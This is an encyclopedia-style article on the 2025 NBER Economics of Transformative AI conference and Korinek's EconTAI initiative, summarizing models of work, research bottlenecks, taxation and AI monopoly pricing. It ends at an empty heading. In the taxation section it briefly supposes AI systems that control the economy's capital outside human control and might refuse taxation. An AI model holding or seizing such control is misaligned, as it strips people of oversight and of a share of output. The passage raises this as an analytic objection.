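# EconTAI workshops and the NBER Economics of Transformative AI conference

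## The meetings, the organizers and the book

The economics of transformative AI is a young field that studies how growth, work, markets and public finance would change if artificial intelligence matched or exceeded people at nearly all mental work. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US network of academic economists that runs conferences and publishes papers and books, held a two-day conference on the subject at Stanford University. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia organized it and edited the sixteen papers into a book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Korinek was also starting a research group in Virginia with nearly the same name, the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, or EconTAI. The similar names can easily lead people to credit the initiative with meetings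 that others ran.

### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI of any kind that is able to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by what it can do, which is essentially all the cognitive work people do.

In their research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the organizers call AI transformative when it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times the historical average, according to a blog summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labor, capital and other inputs, so it rises when people find better ways of doing things, not when they only work longer or buy more machines. If the historical average were 1 percent a year,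 productivity would double in about 70 years at that rate, 23 years at three times the rate and 14 years at five times.

That bar is lower than some others. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a late 2024 draft of the agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, mentions a proposal to speak of TAI only when total output grows by 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. An economy growing that fast doubles in under three years. The draft also covers definitions that count tasks, such as the investor Vinod Khosla's suggestion of AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. The three economists point out a problem with these definitions, which is that the list of human tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1800, and people have moved to other work.

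### The meetings before EconTAI

The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017, and a book edited by Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb followed in 2019. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that this first volume dealt mainly with narrow systems that did one task well. In his talk at the 2017 conference, however, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the brain as a computer made of meat, with "no magic" in it, and thought there was little people do that computers could not eventually be programmed to do. Agrawal opened the 2025 conference by reading from that talk.

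In March 2024 a group met at Asilomar, in California, for a workshop called the Economics of Transformative AI, a name that remained in use. Little information about the workshop is public. In their draft agenda, Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank its "numerous participants" without listing them, and thank the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, for funding and support. The agenda seems to be the workshop's main output, or at least its main publication.

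Korinek organized the next meeting, in San Francisco, around the turn of 2025. An interviewer from the university publication UVA Today reached him on the flight home, and UVA Darden's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* reprints the conversation. Korinek said that participants from the leading AI laboratories included the chief executive of Anthropic and several senior people from OpenAI. Unlike a normal academic conference, the meeting brought together people building the technology and people modelling its consequences. The interview does not give a program or a host institution.

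All three meetings came before EconTAI existed. *UVA professor named to list of most influential people in AI*, a University of Virginia article written after June 2025, still described Korinek as "launching" the initiative, with support from the university's College of Arts and Sciences and with two fellow economists there, Basil Halperin and Lee Lockwood. So the initiative and the NBER conference of 18 and 19 September 2025 date from the same few months. Korinek is involved in both, and Lockwood co-wrote one of the conference papers with him. But the NBER lists three individuals as organizers and does not list EconTAI as a host or funder.

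### What EconTAI has run

The public record is thin and shows only one workshop with EconTAI's name on it, organized by Societal AI at UVA. The *Transformative AI Scenario Planning Workshop* was announced for Saturday 28 March 2026 at the university's School of Data Science in Charlottesville. Students and faculty were to spend three and a half hours in a hypothetical future in which AGI has begun to change society. Each group would consider that future from one perspective (education, economic policy, industry, or society and culture) and draft policy in response. EconTAI co-wrote the scenarios, and Korinek was in the lineup.

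EconTAI did not run several similar events. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab held a conference on 11 December 2025 for its essay collection *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), whose subtitle, "The Economics of Transformative AI", is also the title of a summer course the lab has run. Korinek gave the closing keynote at a December 2025 conference in Virginia, but the LaCross Institute for Ethical AI in Business convened it. EconTAI is better understood as a research group than as a conference series, and Korinek calls it a research group in Columbia Economics' *Alumni Spotlight*.

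### How the Stanford conference worked

The conference met at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Attendance was by invitation, as it is at all NBER conferences, according to the page for NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop* (2025). Each paper got fifty minutes: twenty for the authors, ten for a discussant (an economist assigned to criticize the paper) and twenty for questions. The sixteen sessions came to more than thirteen hours over two days.

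At the opening, Brynjolfsson asked the authors to "suspend disbelief", assume that a very powerful kind of AI exists, and work out what follows in their own field. To describe that AI, he borrowed the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Agrawal and colleagues explain the phrase as millions of systems, each matching or exceeding the brightest people in virtually every cognitive domain and working 10 to 100 times faster than any human.

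The machine described in the charge would not necessarily produce the rate of growth in the research agenda's definition. A data center full of geniuses might raise productivity growth only modestly if some step that AI cannot speed up, such as clinical trials or construction, is a bottleneck for everything else. Much of the disagreement among the papers is about how wide this gap between AI's capability and economic growth would be.

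A conference paper that assumes such AI exists cannot provide evidence about whether or when it will exist. Its results are conditional on that assumption. They would still be correct as deductions if the technology never arrived, but few people would care about them.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft paid for the meeting through the NBER's initiative on digital economics and AI, which Catherine Tucker and Avi Goldfarb lead. The NBER's guidelines forbid policy recommendations in its publications. An author may work out what a tax on AI systems would do, or what level of spending on safety would satisfy a given cost-benefit test, but may not tell a government to adopt either. As a result, many chapters stop before giving the advice a finance ministry would want. The editors still credit the chapter on taxation with "concrete policy solutions", which comes close to describing a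 recommendation.

### The sixteen papers

The publisher's table of contents for *The Economics of Transformative AI* lists the papers in five parts: foundations (I), markets and organization (II), labor and welfare (III), information and knowledge (IV), and policy and the long term (V). Discussants' comments follow each chapter.

| Part | Paper | Authors | Discussants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Genius on Demand: The Value of Transformative Artificial Intelligence | Ajay Agrawal, Joshua S. Gans, Avi Goldfarb | Luis Garicano |
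| I | Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development | Benjamin F. Jones | Bronwyn H. Hall |
| I | Making AI Count: The Next Measurement Frontier | Diane Coyle, John Lourenze Poquiz | Carol Corrado |
| II | Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare | Susan Athey, Fiona Scott Morton | Catherine E. Tucker |
| II | An Economy of AI Agents | Gillian K. Hadfield, Andrew Koh | Kevin A. Bryan |
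| II | The Coasean Singularity? | Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak, Benjamin S. Manning, Andrey Fradkin, John J. Horton | David Rothschild |
| II | Transformative AI and Firms | Aaron Chatterji, Daniel Rock, Eduard Talamàs | Toby Stuart |
| III | How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement? | Sam Manning, Tomás Aguirre | Dimitris Papanikolaou |
| III | We Won't Be Missed: Work and Growth in the AGI World | Pascual Restrepo | Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari, Omeed Maghzian |
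| III | What Is There to Fear in a Post-AGI World? | Betsey Stevenson | Ioana Marinescu |
| III | Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium | Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan, Sophia L. Pink, Ashesh Rambachan | Abhishek Nagaraj |
| IV | AI's Use of Knowledge in Society | Erik Brynjolfsson, Zoë Hitzig | Avi Goldfarb |
| IV | Science in the Age of Algorithms | Sendhil Mullainathan, Ashesh Rambachan | Ajay Agrawal, John McHale, Alexander Oettl |
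| IV | The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem | Joseph E. Stiglitz, Màxim Ventura-Bolet | Wei Li |
| V | Public Finance in the Age of AI: A Primer | Anton Korinek, Lee M. Lockwood | Matthew Weinzierl |
| V | How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk? | Charles I. Jones | Judith Chevalier |

There were 33 authors and 20 discussants, with some overlap. Each of the three editors has a paper in the book. Goldfarb and Agrawal each wrote one chapter and discussed another, and Tucker, who runs the sponsoring initiative with Goldfarb, also discussed a chapter. The field is small, and the people who planned the research also did a fair amount of it. This is common at NBER conferences, but it means that the discussants' criticism comes from close colleagues.

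The book's publication year is 2026, although the NBER's web page for the chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025) cites it as a University of Chicago Press book of 2025. A standard catalogue of economics publications lists it as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026), *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and a bookseller's entry for *Economics of Transformative AI* (2026) gives the hardback's publication date as 21 September 2026. The 2025 date most likely reflects the year of the conference and of the papers' first versions, several of which the NBER had released by then.

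### Objections to the premise and to the field

The editors concede that the timing and feasibility of transformative AI are uncertain, but argue that it deserves careful analysis because its probability is not zero and its consequences would be very large. This is hard to fault as an argument for doing some work on the question. Deciding how much work to do also requires an estimate of the probability, because the same reasoning would apply to many other unlikely events with enormous consequences.

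The introduction is weaker than it could be because it opens with forecasts from the leaders of AI companies, who have products to sell and capital to raise. Some of them expect AI to match human intelligence in less than five years. The 2024 draft of the agenda had a more useful source in Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Forecasters there predicted when an AI system would be able to outperform most people on a broad set of cognitive and physical tasks. Their median answer was 2062 in 2020, 2042 in 2022 and 2032 by late 2024. A shift of thirty years in about four is a reason both to take the scenario seriously and to avoid relying too heavily on any one of those dates.

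Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue against waiting. They expect the changes to come slowly and then suddenly, as exponential processes do, in which case economists who wait for clear evidence would start too late to be useful. I would put more weight on this argument than on the forecasts, because tax systems and labor law take years to redesign, and building a model that turns out to be unnecessary wastes little effort.

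Many economists remain doubtful. Economists have spent decades telling the public that automation does not cause permanent unemployment, because the amount of work to be done is not fixed (the belief that it is fixed is called the "lump of labor fallacy"). Korinek told UVA Today, in the interview that UVA Darden reprinted, that this experience may make it harder for them to notice when the rules change. That may explain their doubt, but it does not show that they are wrong, and two centuries of data support their view.

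Some people who do expect very powerful AI doubt that economics is well suited to studying it. They say the field has a poor record on advanced AI and leads those who use it to expect ordinary change. Its models tend to keep familiar categories, such as the division between capital and labor, that capable enough machines might erase. These critics would rather support programs in which economics is one discipline among several, particularly if little time is left to build a new field. The organizers partly address this in their draft agenda, which calls for interdisciplinary work and covers safety and the meaning of life without jobs. Still, Brynjolfsson addressed his charge at Stanford to economists, and whether they broke with their usual assumptions has to be judged paper by paper.

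### What the organizers did next

The research agenda began before the conference and continued after it. It appeared as an NBER working paper in 2025 and in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, in 2026. It sets out nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth; invention and innovation; income distribution; the concentration of decision-making and power; geoeconomics; information and knowledge; AI safety and alignment; meaning and well-being; and the dynamics of the transition.

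Under each heading, the three economists pose questions for other researchers. On growth, for example, they ask how to detect early signs of an AI-driven explosion and what the main bottlenecks would be. On safety, they ask what economic incentives companies have to build safe systems and how the costs of safety compare with its benefits. The conference volume covers most of these topics, but unevenly. None of its sixteen papers is mainly about geoeconomics, which in the agenda means deterrence, alliances and cyber warfare, though governments may feel the most pressure there.

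On 13 July 2026 the organizers and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, released a short public statement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatures, including those of sixteen Nobel laureates. According to the statement, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include large-scale job losses, and the opportunities include big gains in living standards. The statement calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the change and to build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people. Two days later Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported about 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson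 and Tyler Cowen on the right.

Such a broad range of people could sign partly because the first two points say only what "may" or "could" happen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reads the statement as a request for better instruments from people who admit that they cannot see ahead, and that seems right. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a laureate and a prominent skeptic of claims about AI and productivity, signed it and spoke of the need to redirect AI for the benefit of workers. One can want that without expecting AI to amount to a country of geniuses. The signatures are good evidence that economists now regard the question as respectable, which is a change, but they don't help much in judging how likely the scenario is. Although the third point names no particular policy, it calls for action in a way that the NBER's rule would not have allowed in the volume.

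By then one of the organizers, Korinek, worked for an AI company. He had joined Anthropic's ten-member Economic Advisory Council in June 2025, three months before the Stanford conference (Hendrick 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). In early 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining its economic research team, on leave from the University of Virginia, to lead work on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. Buie-Moltz, in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, gives his title as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies. Anthropic's announcement also named Zoë Hitzig, whose new job was to connect the company's economic research to the training of its models. Hitzig wrote a chapter of the volume with Brynjolfsson and had previously studied AI's social and economic impacts at OpenAI.

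Korinek was therefore advising Anthropic while helping to choose the conference's premise, which borrowed words from Anthropic's chief executive, and was on the company's staff when the book went on sale. The other two editors have more usual commercial ties. In disclosures that the NBER publishes, Agrawal reports shares in several technology companies, seats on two company boards, and paid speaking and consulting. Brynjolfsson's lab is partly funded by industry, and some of Brynjolfsson's many talks were paid.

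Money and employment are more likely to affect the choice of questions than the derivations in a theoretical paper, which anyone can check. A scenario in which the AI companies succeed at what they are attempting suits them, even when the consequences look grim. Still, the volume does not read like a brief for the companies, since it has chapters on monopoly, taxing AI systems and the risk of human extinction.

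Working inside a laboratory also has an advantage. Anthropic says that its new institute, which houses the economics team, can draw on information that only the builders of the most advanced systems have. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper the company hosts, states that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily Anthropic's. Outside economists can test a model like the one in that paper by changing its assumptions, but they can test work that relies on a company's internal data only if the company lets them see the data.

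## Theory of work, innovation and taxation

Four of the volume's chapters use theory to study work, research and taxes. Each specifies what people and machines can do, assumes that someone allocates them well, and derives who does what and who gets paid. The chapters use little data, so their results depend heavily on their assumptions, above all about what stays scarce once intelligence is cheap.

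### Routine workers and geniuses

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) represent knowledge as a line on which every point is a question. Only the question in the middle has a known answer. Nearby questions tend to have similar answers, so a worker can use the known answer to guess others, but the guesses get less reliable as the distance d from the known point increases.

A routine worker, such as a paralegal applying precedent, only extrapolates from what is known. If a question lies at distance d from what is known, the worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q, where q is the distance beyond which a guess is too unreliable to act on and the worker gives no answer. A genius works out the exact answer to any question, at a cost that grows with the square of the distance. After subtracting that cost, the answer is worth 1 − ηd², where a lower η means a more efficient genius. A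 manager sees where each question lies and assigns it to the worker who adds the most value.

When geniuses are scarce, the manager should assign them to questions at or near the edge of what routine workers can handle, where they add the most. On easy questions a routine worker does about as well, and on the most remote questions geniuses' costs are highest.

The model then adds an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, whose cost parameter η(AI) is at least as high as the human one. In the short run, the manager doesn't reassign the routine workers' questions. A human genius outperforms the AI by (η(AI) − η)d², which grows with distance d, so human geniuses move to the most novel questions. AI takes over their less distant questions and answers many that nobody answered before. In the long run, the manager reassigns all the questions, and AI competes with the routine workers too. It does at least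 as well as they do at every distance if η(AI) is no more than 1/q².

For example, let q be 0.4, so that the threshold is 6.25, and let η be 2 for human geniuses and 6 for AI. At a distance of 0.2, the routine worker's answer is worth 0.50, the AI's 0.76 and the human genius's 0.92. The AI still takes every routine question, even though its η is three times the human genius's. The condition that Agrawal and colleagues derive requires only that AI outperform the routine worker. It does not include the human η, although they write in their abstract that AI may displace routine workers completely if its efficiency approaches that of human geniuses.

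Other results depend on the shape of the curves. If η(AI) is above 1/q², routine workers keep the hardest questions in their range and lose the easy ones. This odd result arises because a squared cost is almost zero near the known point. If the cost rose in proportion to distance, AI would take over all the routine questions or none. The model also has no wages and no market price for AI, so "displaced" means only that the manager has a better option.

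Garicano (2025), the discussant, objects in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that asking who does a task more cheaply is a partial-equilibrium argument, which holds prices fixed while AI spreads through the whole economy. Garicano instead uses a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, in which AI solves a fraction z of the problems it attempts and each solved problem is worth 1.

If there are more valuable problems than the available compute can handle, compute has a price, and people keep their jobs because every problem they solve saves compute. If there is more than enough compute for the available problems, the outcome depends on whether AI is autonomous, meaning that it can attempt a problem without any human action. With autonomous AI, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and income goes to whoever owns the scarce problems. If each job still needs a person, all income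 goes to labor and wages move closer together. Garicano's example of jobs that still need a person is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet in 2025 demand and pay for them were at record highs, because liability and messy real cases meant that each job still needed a person.

The supply of problems can also grow. In Garicano's model, entrepreneurs can turn messy needs into tasks that AI can attempt, at a cost C for specifying the job, finding the data and checking the result. If C is below z, they keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again and rents for z − C. With z at 0.8 and C at 0.3, compute earns 0.5 per problem, and human time that saves compute has value. With C at 0.9, nobody creates new tasks. Human work therefore loses its economic value, as the work of horses did, only if AI is autonomous, compute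 exceeds the available opportunities, and new tasks cost too much to define.

This corrects the chapter, but it relies on the assumption that the thousandth new problem is worth as much as the first. If people had their most pressing needs met first, the creation of new tasks would stop sooner.

### Bottlenecks in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) examines how AI would affect the pace of research in a given field. He treats research as a set of tasks and progress as a kind of average of how much of each task gets done, with a parameter θ setting the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so a huge improvement in one task raises the whole. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the smallest entries dominate, so the tasks that get done least are bottlenecks. For example, the ordinary average of 1 and 1,000,000 is about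 500,000, while their harmonic mean is about 2.

A laboratory with a fixed budget then divides its money between machines and people. For θ = −1, Jones's formula for the initial speed-up in research is:

speed-up = 1 / [ s(1 − ρ(1 − γ)) / (γ√λ) + ρ(1 − s) ]²

Here s is the share of the budget that goes to machines, γ is the share of tasks that machines already do, λ is how many times better the machines become, and ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. Jones sets s to one third, in line with US and OECD statistics, and γ to one half for illustration.

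If people keep all their current tasks, the speed-up from better machines is at most 1/(2/3)², or 2.25. It reaches this limit when machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, which makes the first term vanish. Machine tasks made up a third of the drag on progress, and removing that drag multiplies progress by 1.5. They also used a third of the budget, and moving that money to human tasks multiplies progress by 1.5 again.

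The formula gives these speed-ups for other cases:

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines 10 times better | Machines infinitely better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 56 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |

The share of human research tasks that machines take over matters more than how well they do them. Machines that are ten times better and take over 80 percent of these tasks do more for research than infinitely good machines that take over half. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold speed-up. With these parameters, machines cannot achieve that, however intelligent they are, until they take over a little more than half of what human researchers now do.

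The threshold is sensitive to θ, falling to about 30 percent with weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2). The main evidence for θ = −1 is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. But they based their estimates on differences in the people on research teams, and machines might combine with people differently.

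The other evidence is historical. Jones notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. *AI and Our Economic Future*, a 2026 essay by Charles I. Jones, who also wrote the volume's chapter on existential risk, makes the same point about the whole economy. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. These comparisons are good evidence that brilliance at a few tasks is not enough to produce similarly large gains overall. They are weaker evidence about AI that takes over most tasks, since no earlier machine did that.

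Bronwyn Hall, the discussant, contributed the example of particle physics, which Benjamin Jones cites. Computing transformed key tasks in that field, but people's share of the important tasks stayed high, partly because new tools can create new human work. The example supports the bottleneck argument but complicates the model, in which automation only shrinks the list of human tasks.

Two further adjustments lower the estimates. Much of a laboratory's non-labor spending goes on buildings, microscopes and accelerators, and if AI covers only half of the non-labor tasks, the cap of 2.25 falls to 1.44. Bottlenecks also apply a second time across the economy, where slow fields hold back the rest. Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development. Even a modest rise in productivity growth, from 1.8 to 2.6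 percent a year, would make living standards about 50 times higher after 150 years.

Jones shows how much limits such as experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would reduce innovation if they exist, and leaves their size in each field to measurement. The volume's editors, Agrawal and colleagues, overstate this result when they write that Jones demonstrates how these three factors limit innovation even with unlimited intelligence, because the equations contain no regulator and no delay in adoption. A country of geniuses could presumably do nearly all the thinking, so researchers need to measure how much of each field's work is something other than thinking.

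### Wages tied to the cost of compute

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) removes Jones's cap by assuming that AGI exists and that compute grows without limit. Given enough compute, machines can then do every kind of work, including physical work, for which computers control the hardware. Replacing one unit of human work of a given type takes α units of compute, where α may be very large but is finite. The economy therefore gets L + Q/α units of that work done, where L is the labor and Q the compute assigned to it.

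Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot rise forever unless the economy does more bottleneck work or the value of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are energy, food, logistics and science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price will still not rise without limit. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, and perhaps academic economics as examples.

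All bottleneck work ends up automated. If people alone did some of it, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold back the economy, so eventually it pays to put compute there. People may go on working alongside the machines, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the case where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where H is the whole workforce expressed in compute, that is, the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. Before AGI, labor and machines multiplied each other's effect. Here they simply add up.

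A worker whose job would take 10 units of compute frees 10 units by doing it, and a competitive employer pays what those units would produce, 10A. This is the upper limit on the wage, because compute could do the job for the same price. People in supplementary jobs that remain unautomated earn less than this limit, since otherwise automating the job would be profitable.

With 100 such workers and A equal to 2, combined wages are 2,000. If the economy has 1,000 units of compute, output is 4,000 and the labor share is 50 percent. If compute grows to 99,000 units, output rises to 200,000 but combined wages stay at 2,000, so the labor share falls to 1 percent and all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

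How soon the labor share would collapse depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's computers at about 10^21. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would take thousands to millions of times today's computing capacity. The collapse would then be a long way off, unless software did human work with far less computing than a brain uses.

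Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A representative group of workers, if fenced off in a zone without AGI, could produce what they did before. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that is already efficient. Particular workers can still lose, because the proof covers only the sum of wages. The proof also assumes that labor and compute are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for them and the guarantee fails, although wages and the returns to those other resources together still rise.

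How those workers' wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, automation spreads gradually and people move between tasks, with temporary dips in pay. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms adopt each breakthrough immediately, and a worker's wage drops suddenly when the last task that only people could do is automated.

When AGI also does science, output grows faster than compute but still does not explode. Restrepo differs from Jones on research because he assumes that machines can do every scientific task, which leaves no human bottleneck.

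In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) mainly doubt that workers gain. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but the economy is already partly automated, and going from partial to full automation could lower wages. Past automation cut pay when it took over workers' most expert tasks. The discussants add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to keep workers from being paid what they contribute. These are strong objections, because Restrepo's finding that workers gain depends on the comparison with no automation and on competitive pay.

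They also question the model's assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling all labor and compute doubles output. Limited supplies of rare minerals could prevent that, and so could changes in what consumers buy as they get richer. They are less concerned about the definition of AGI. Compute cannot replace an athlete, since the human struggle is the product, but they show that growth can continue without everything being automated.

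Finally, Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues point out that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. AI chips have improved faster, and from 2014 to 2023 better algorithms had the same effect on language model training as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with 45-fold for more efficient hardware. The discussants expect both kinds of improvement to reach limits, after which more compute would cost proportionally more. AI could then be able to do a job for years before it became cheap enough to use.

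### Taxing consumption, then machines

Korinek and Lockwood start *Public Finance in the Age of AI* from the premise that if the labor share falls toward zero, so does the share of output that governments can collect by taxing work. They define "transformative AI" more narrowly than the conference did, as machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work.

In their first stage, labor becomes less important but people are still the consumers. The most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income (not Restrepo's α) and ε measures how strongly hours of work respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is half of output when capital gets a third of income, and under 10 percent when capital gets 90 percent. The United States collects about 25 percent of its output in taxes. At that ε,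 labor taxes could not raise that much at any rate once labor's share of income fell below about 29 percent.

The replacement is a tax on consumption. A 25 percent tax added to prices means that $100 buys $80 worth of goods, the same as taking 20 percent of everyone's wages and existing wealth and leaving prices alone. The tax reaches the owners of capital when they spend, and because the rate is the same every year, they gain nothing by spending early. A tax on the normal return to capital, the return needed to attract an investment, does discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI services in this stage when final consumers buy them, and they treat taxes on firms' compute and robots as second best. Rents, the returns above that normal level, are a good target for taxes at every stage.

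Taken literally, the model without labor implies that the best consumption tax is infinitely high, with the proceeds handed out equally, because there is nothing left for the tax to discourage. In practice, evasion and black markets limit how high the rate can go, and under such a limit some tax on capital becomes worthwhile.

In the second stage, even consumption is too small a tax base. AI systems own the capital and use most of what they produce for their own expansion or other aims, so people benefit only if the government takes a part each year. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. Their optimal rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. At β = 0.96 the rate is 4 percent, and more patient people would choose a lower rate.

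AI productivity drops out of the formula because two effects of faster growth cancel exactly under the main model's logarithmic utility function. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, which favors a lower tax, but it also makes people in the future richer, which favors taking more now. A footnote in the chapter shows that this result is not general, although Agrawal and colleagues, in their introduction, present it as a general insight that the rate depends on patience and not on AI productivity. When people are less willing to shift consumption over time, which Korinek and Lockwood call the empirically most relevant case, the optimal rate is about 11 percent if capital yields 20 percent a year and 20 percent if it yields 50 percent.

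The 4 percent tax applies to the capital itself as well as the year's gain, so when capital grows 20 percent before tax, the tax takes almost a quarter of that gain.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) finds these changes less radical than the chapter suggests. Most rich countries already tax consumption heavily, and most tax dividends, profits and capital gains, regardless of the theory. Weinzierl thinks one reason is that such taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that standard models leave out and that would matter more if a few owners of AI became very rich.

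Weinzierl worries more about people without work. Redistribution in the model means paying everyone the same amount, but Weinzierl would rather see subsidies for work, including tasks that are meaningful but badly paid. Korinek and Lockwood reply in a footnote that such subsidies make sense only if work has benefits for society or for the workers themselves that people don't take into account. Whether it does is partly an empirical question that can't be answered with the model.

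The hardest objection to the second stage is that the chapter does not explain why AI systems that control the economy's capital, and that people do not control, would let anyone tax them. The harvesting result makes more sense under Korinek and Lockwood's alternative readings, in which a few people with more money than they can spend own the AI, or a government or nonprofit runs it for human benefit.

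### Where the models disagree

The four chapters model different economies. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume unlimited AI, whereas in Restrepo's model compute is always scarce enough to have a price, which keeps wages above zero. Garicano shows that either can happen, and that employment depends on which does. Korinek and Lockwood change the labor share directly, without explaining what determines it, and study the effects.

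Two of the chapters together give a milder picture of public finance than either gives alone. If wages hold steady while output multiplies, as Restrepo finds, a labor tax would keep raising about as much real revenue as before. Governments could still pay for today's services, but they could not use a labor tax to share out the new wealth, so the case for taxing consumption or capital would rest mostly on inequality.

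Models like these are useful for showing that a conclusion does not follow, for example that cheap AI need not mean mass unemployment and that machines of genius need not mean explosive growth. They also show which quantities matter, but cannot supply their values. These quantities are the strength of bottlenecks, the share of research tasks that AI can take over, the compute needed to replace a worker, and the cost of turning a need into a task. Most of the results also assume that resources go where they are most productive, with a manager who routes every question correctly or markets that pay workers and owners exactly what they add. Neither Restrepo's wage formula nor his guarantee for total wages allows for the possibility that a few dominant AI companies could charge more for compute than it costs.

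## Theory of markets, firms and information

### Importing AI from a monopolist

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) allows for a dominant AI company, whereas Restrepo does not. Athey and Scott Morton model a country that buys its AI from a single foreign company, so the company's earnings leave the country. This describes countries that build no AI of their own. They think it may also be a useful approximation where the profits of domestic AI companies reach few people.

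In a standard trade model, expensive AI can protect the workers it would replace, much as a tariff protects workers from imports. The chapter's main model largely removes this protection by making adoption all or nothing. A firm that adopts AI needs no unskilled workers, so a slightly higher AI price doesn't lead it to rehire any and only makes its products more expensive. The displaced workers move to the rest of the economy, where their wage falls because there are more of them.

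For a numerical case, suppose people spend half their income on goods and half on services. Before AI, a unit of goods takes an hour of unskilled work, which costs $10. Then AI takes over that work. The five eighths of unskilled workers who used to make goods move into services, and the extra supply of labor halves the unskilled wage to about $5. Compared with the economy without AI, the results are:

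| What the AI company charges goods producers | Unskilled real wage | National real income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 per unit | −5% | +69% |
| $5 per unit | −33% | +20% |
| $2.50 per unit plus an access fee | −38% | −5% |

The example also assumes that skilled workers all work in services and earn 70 percent of the income there, and that halving the number of goods producers hurts consumers as much as doubling the price of goods. The AI company spends its fees on the country's services. (Some such assumption is necessary because Athey and Scott Morton treat both sectors as nontraded, which leaves open how the country pays for its AI.)

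The AI company can charge at most about $5 per unit, because above that a goods producer would do better to hire displaced workers. In the last row, each producer also pays an access fee as large as its other fixed costs. Fewer producers can then cover their costs, so consumers have less variety. The AI company earns more this way than with the $5 fee alone. A government that capped only the usage fee, at $2.50, could therefore get the outcome in the last row instead of the first. This is why Athey and Scott Morton find that regulating one fee just shifts the company's revenue to the other.

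Unskilled workers in the example suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Their real wage falls when AI arrives at a low price, and falls again when the price rises. But if AI costs less than about $2.27 per unit, goods become so cheap that unskilled workers gain even on half their old wage. Being more productive in the jobs they move to would also help them, so training and public spending on teaching or nursing matter as much in this model as competition policy. And if services need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, a higher access fee can even help the unskilled.

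### Who pays for news

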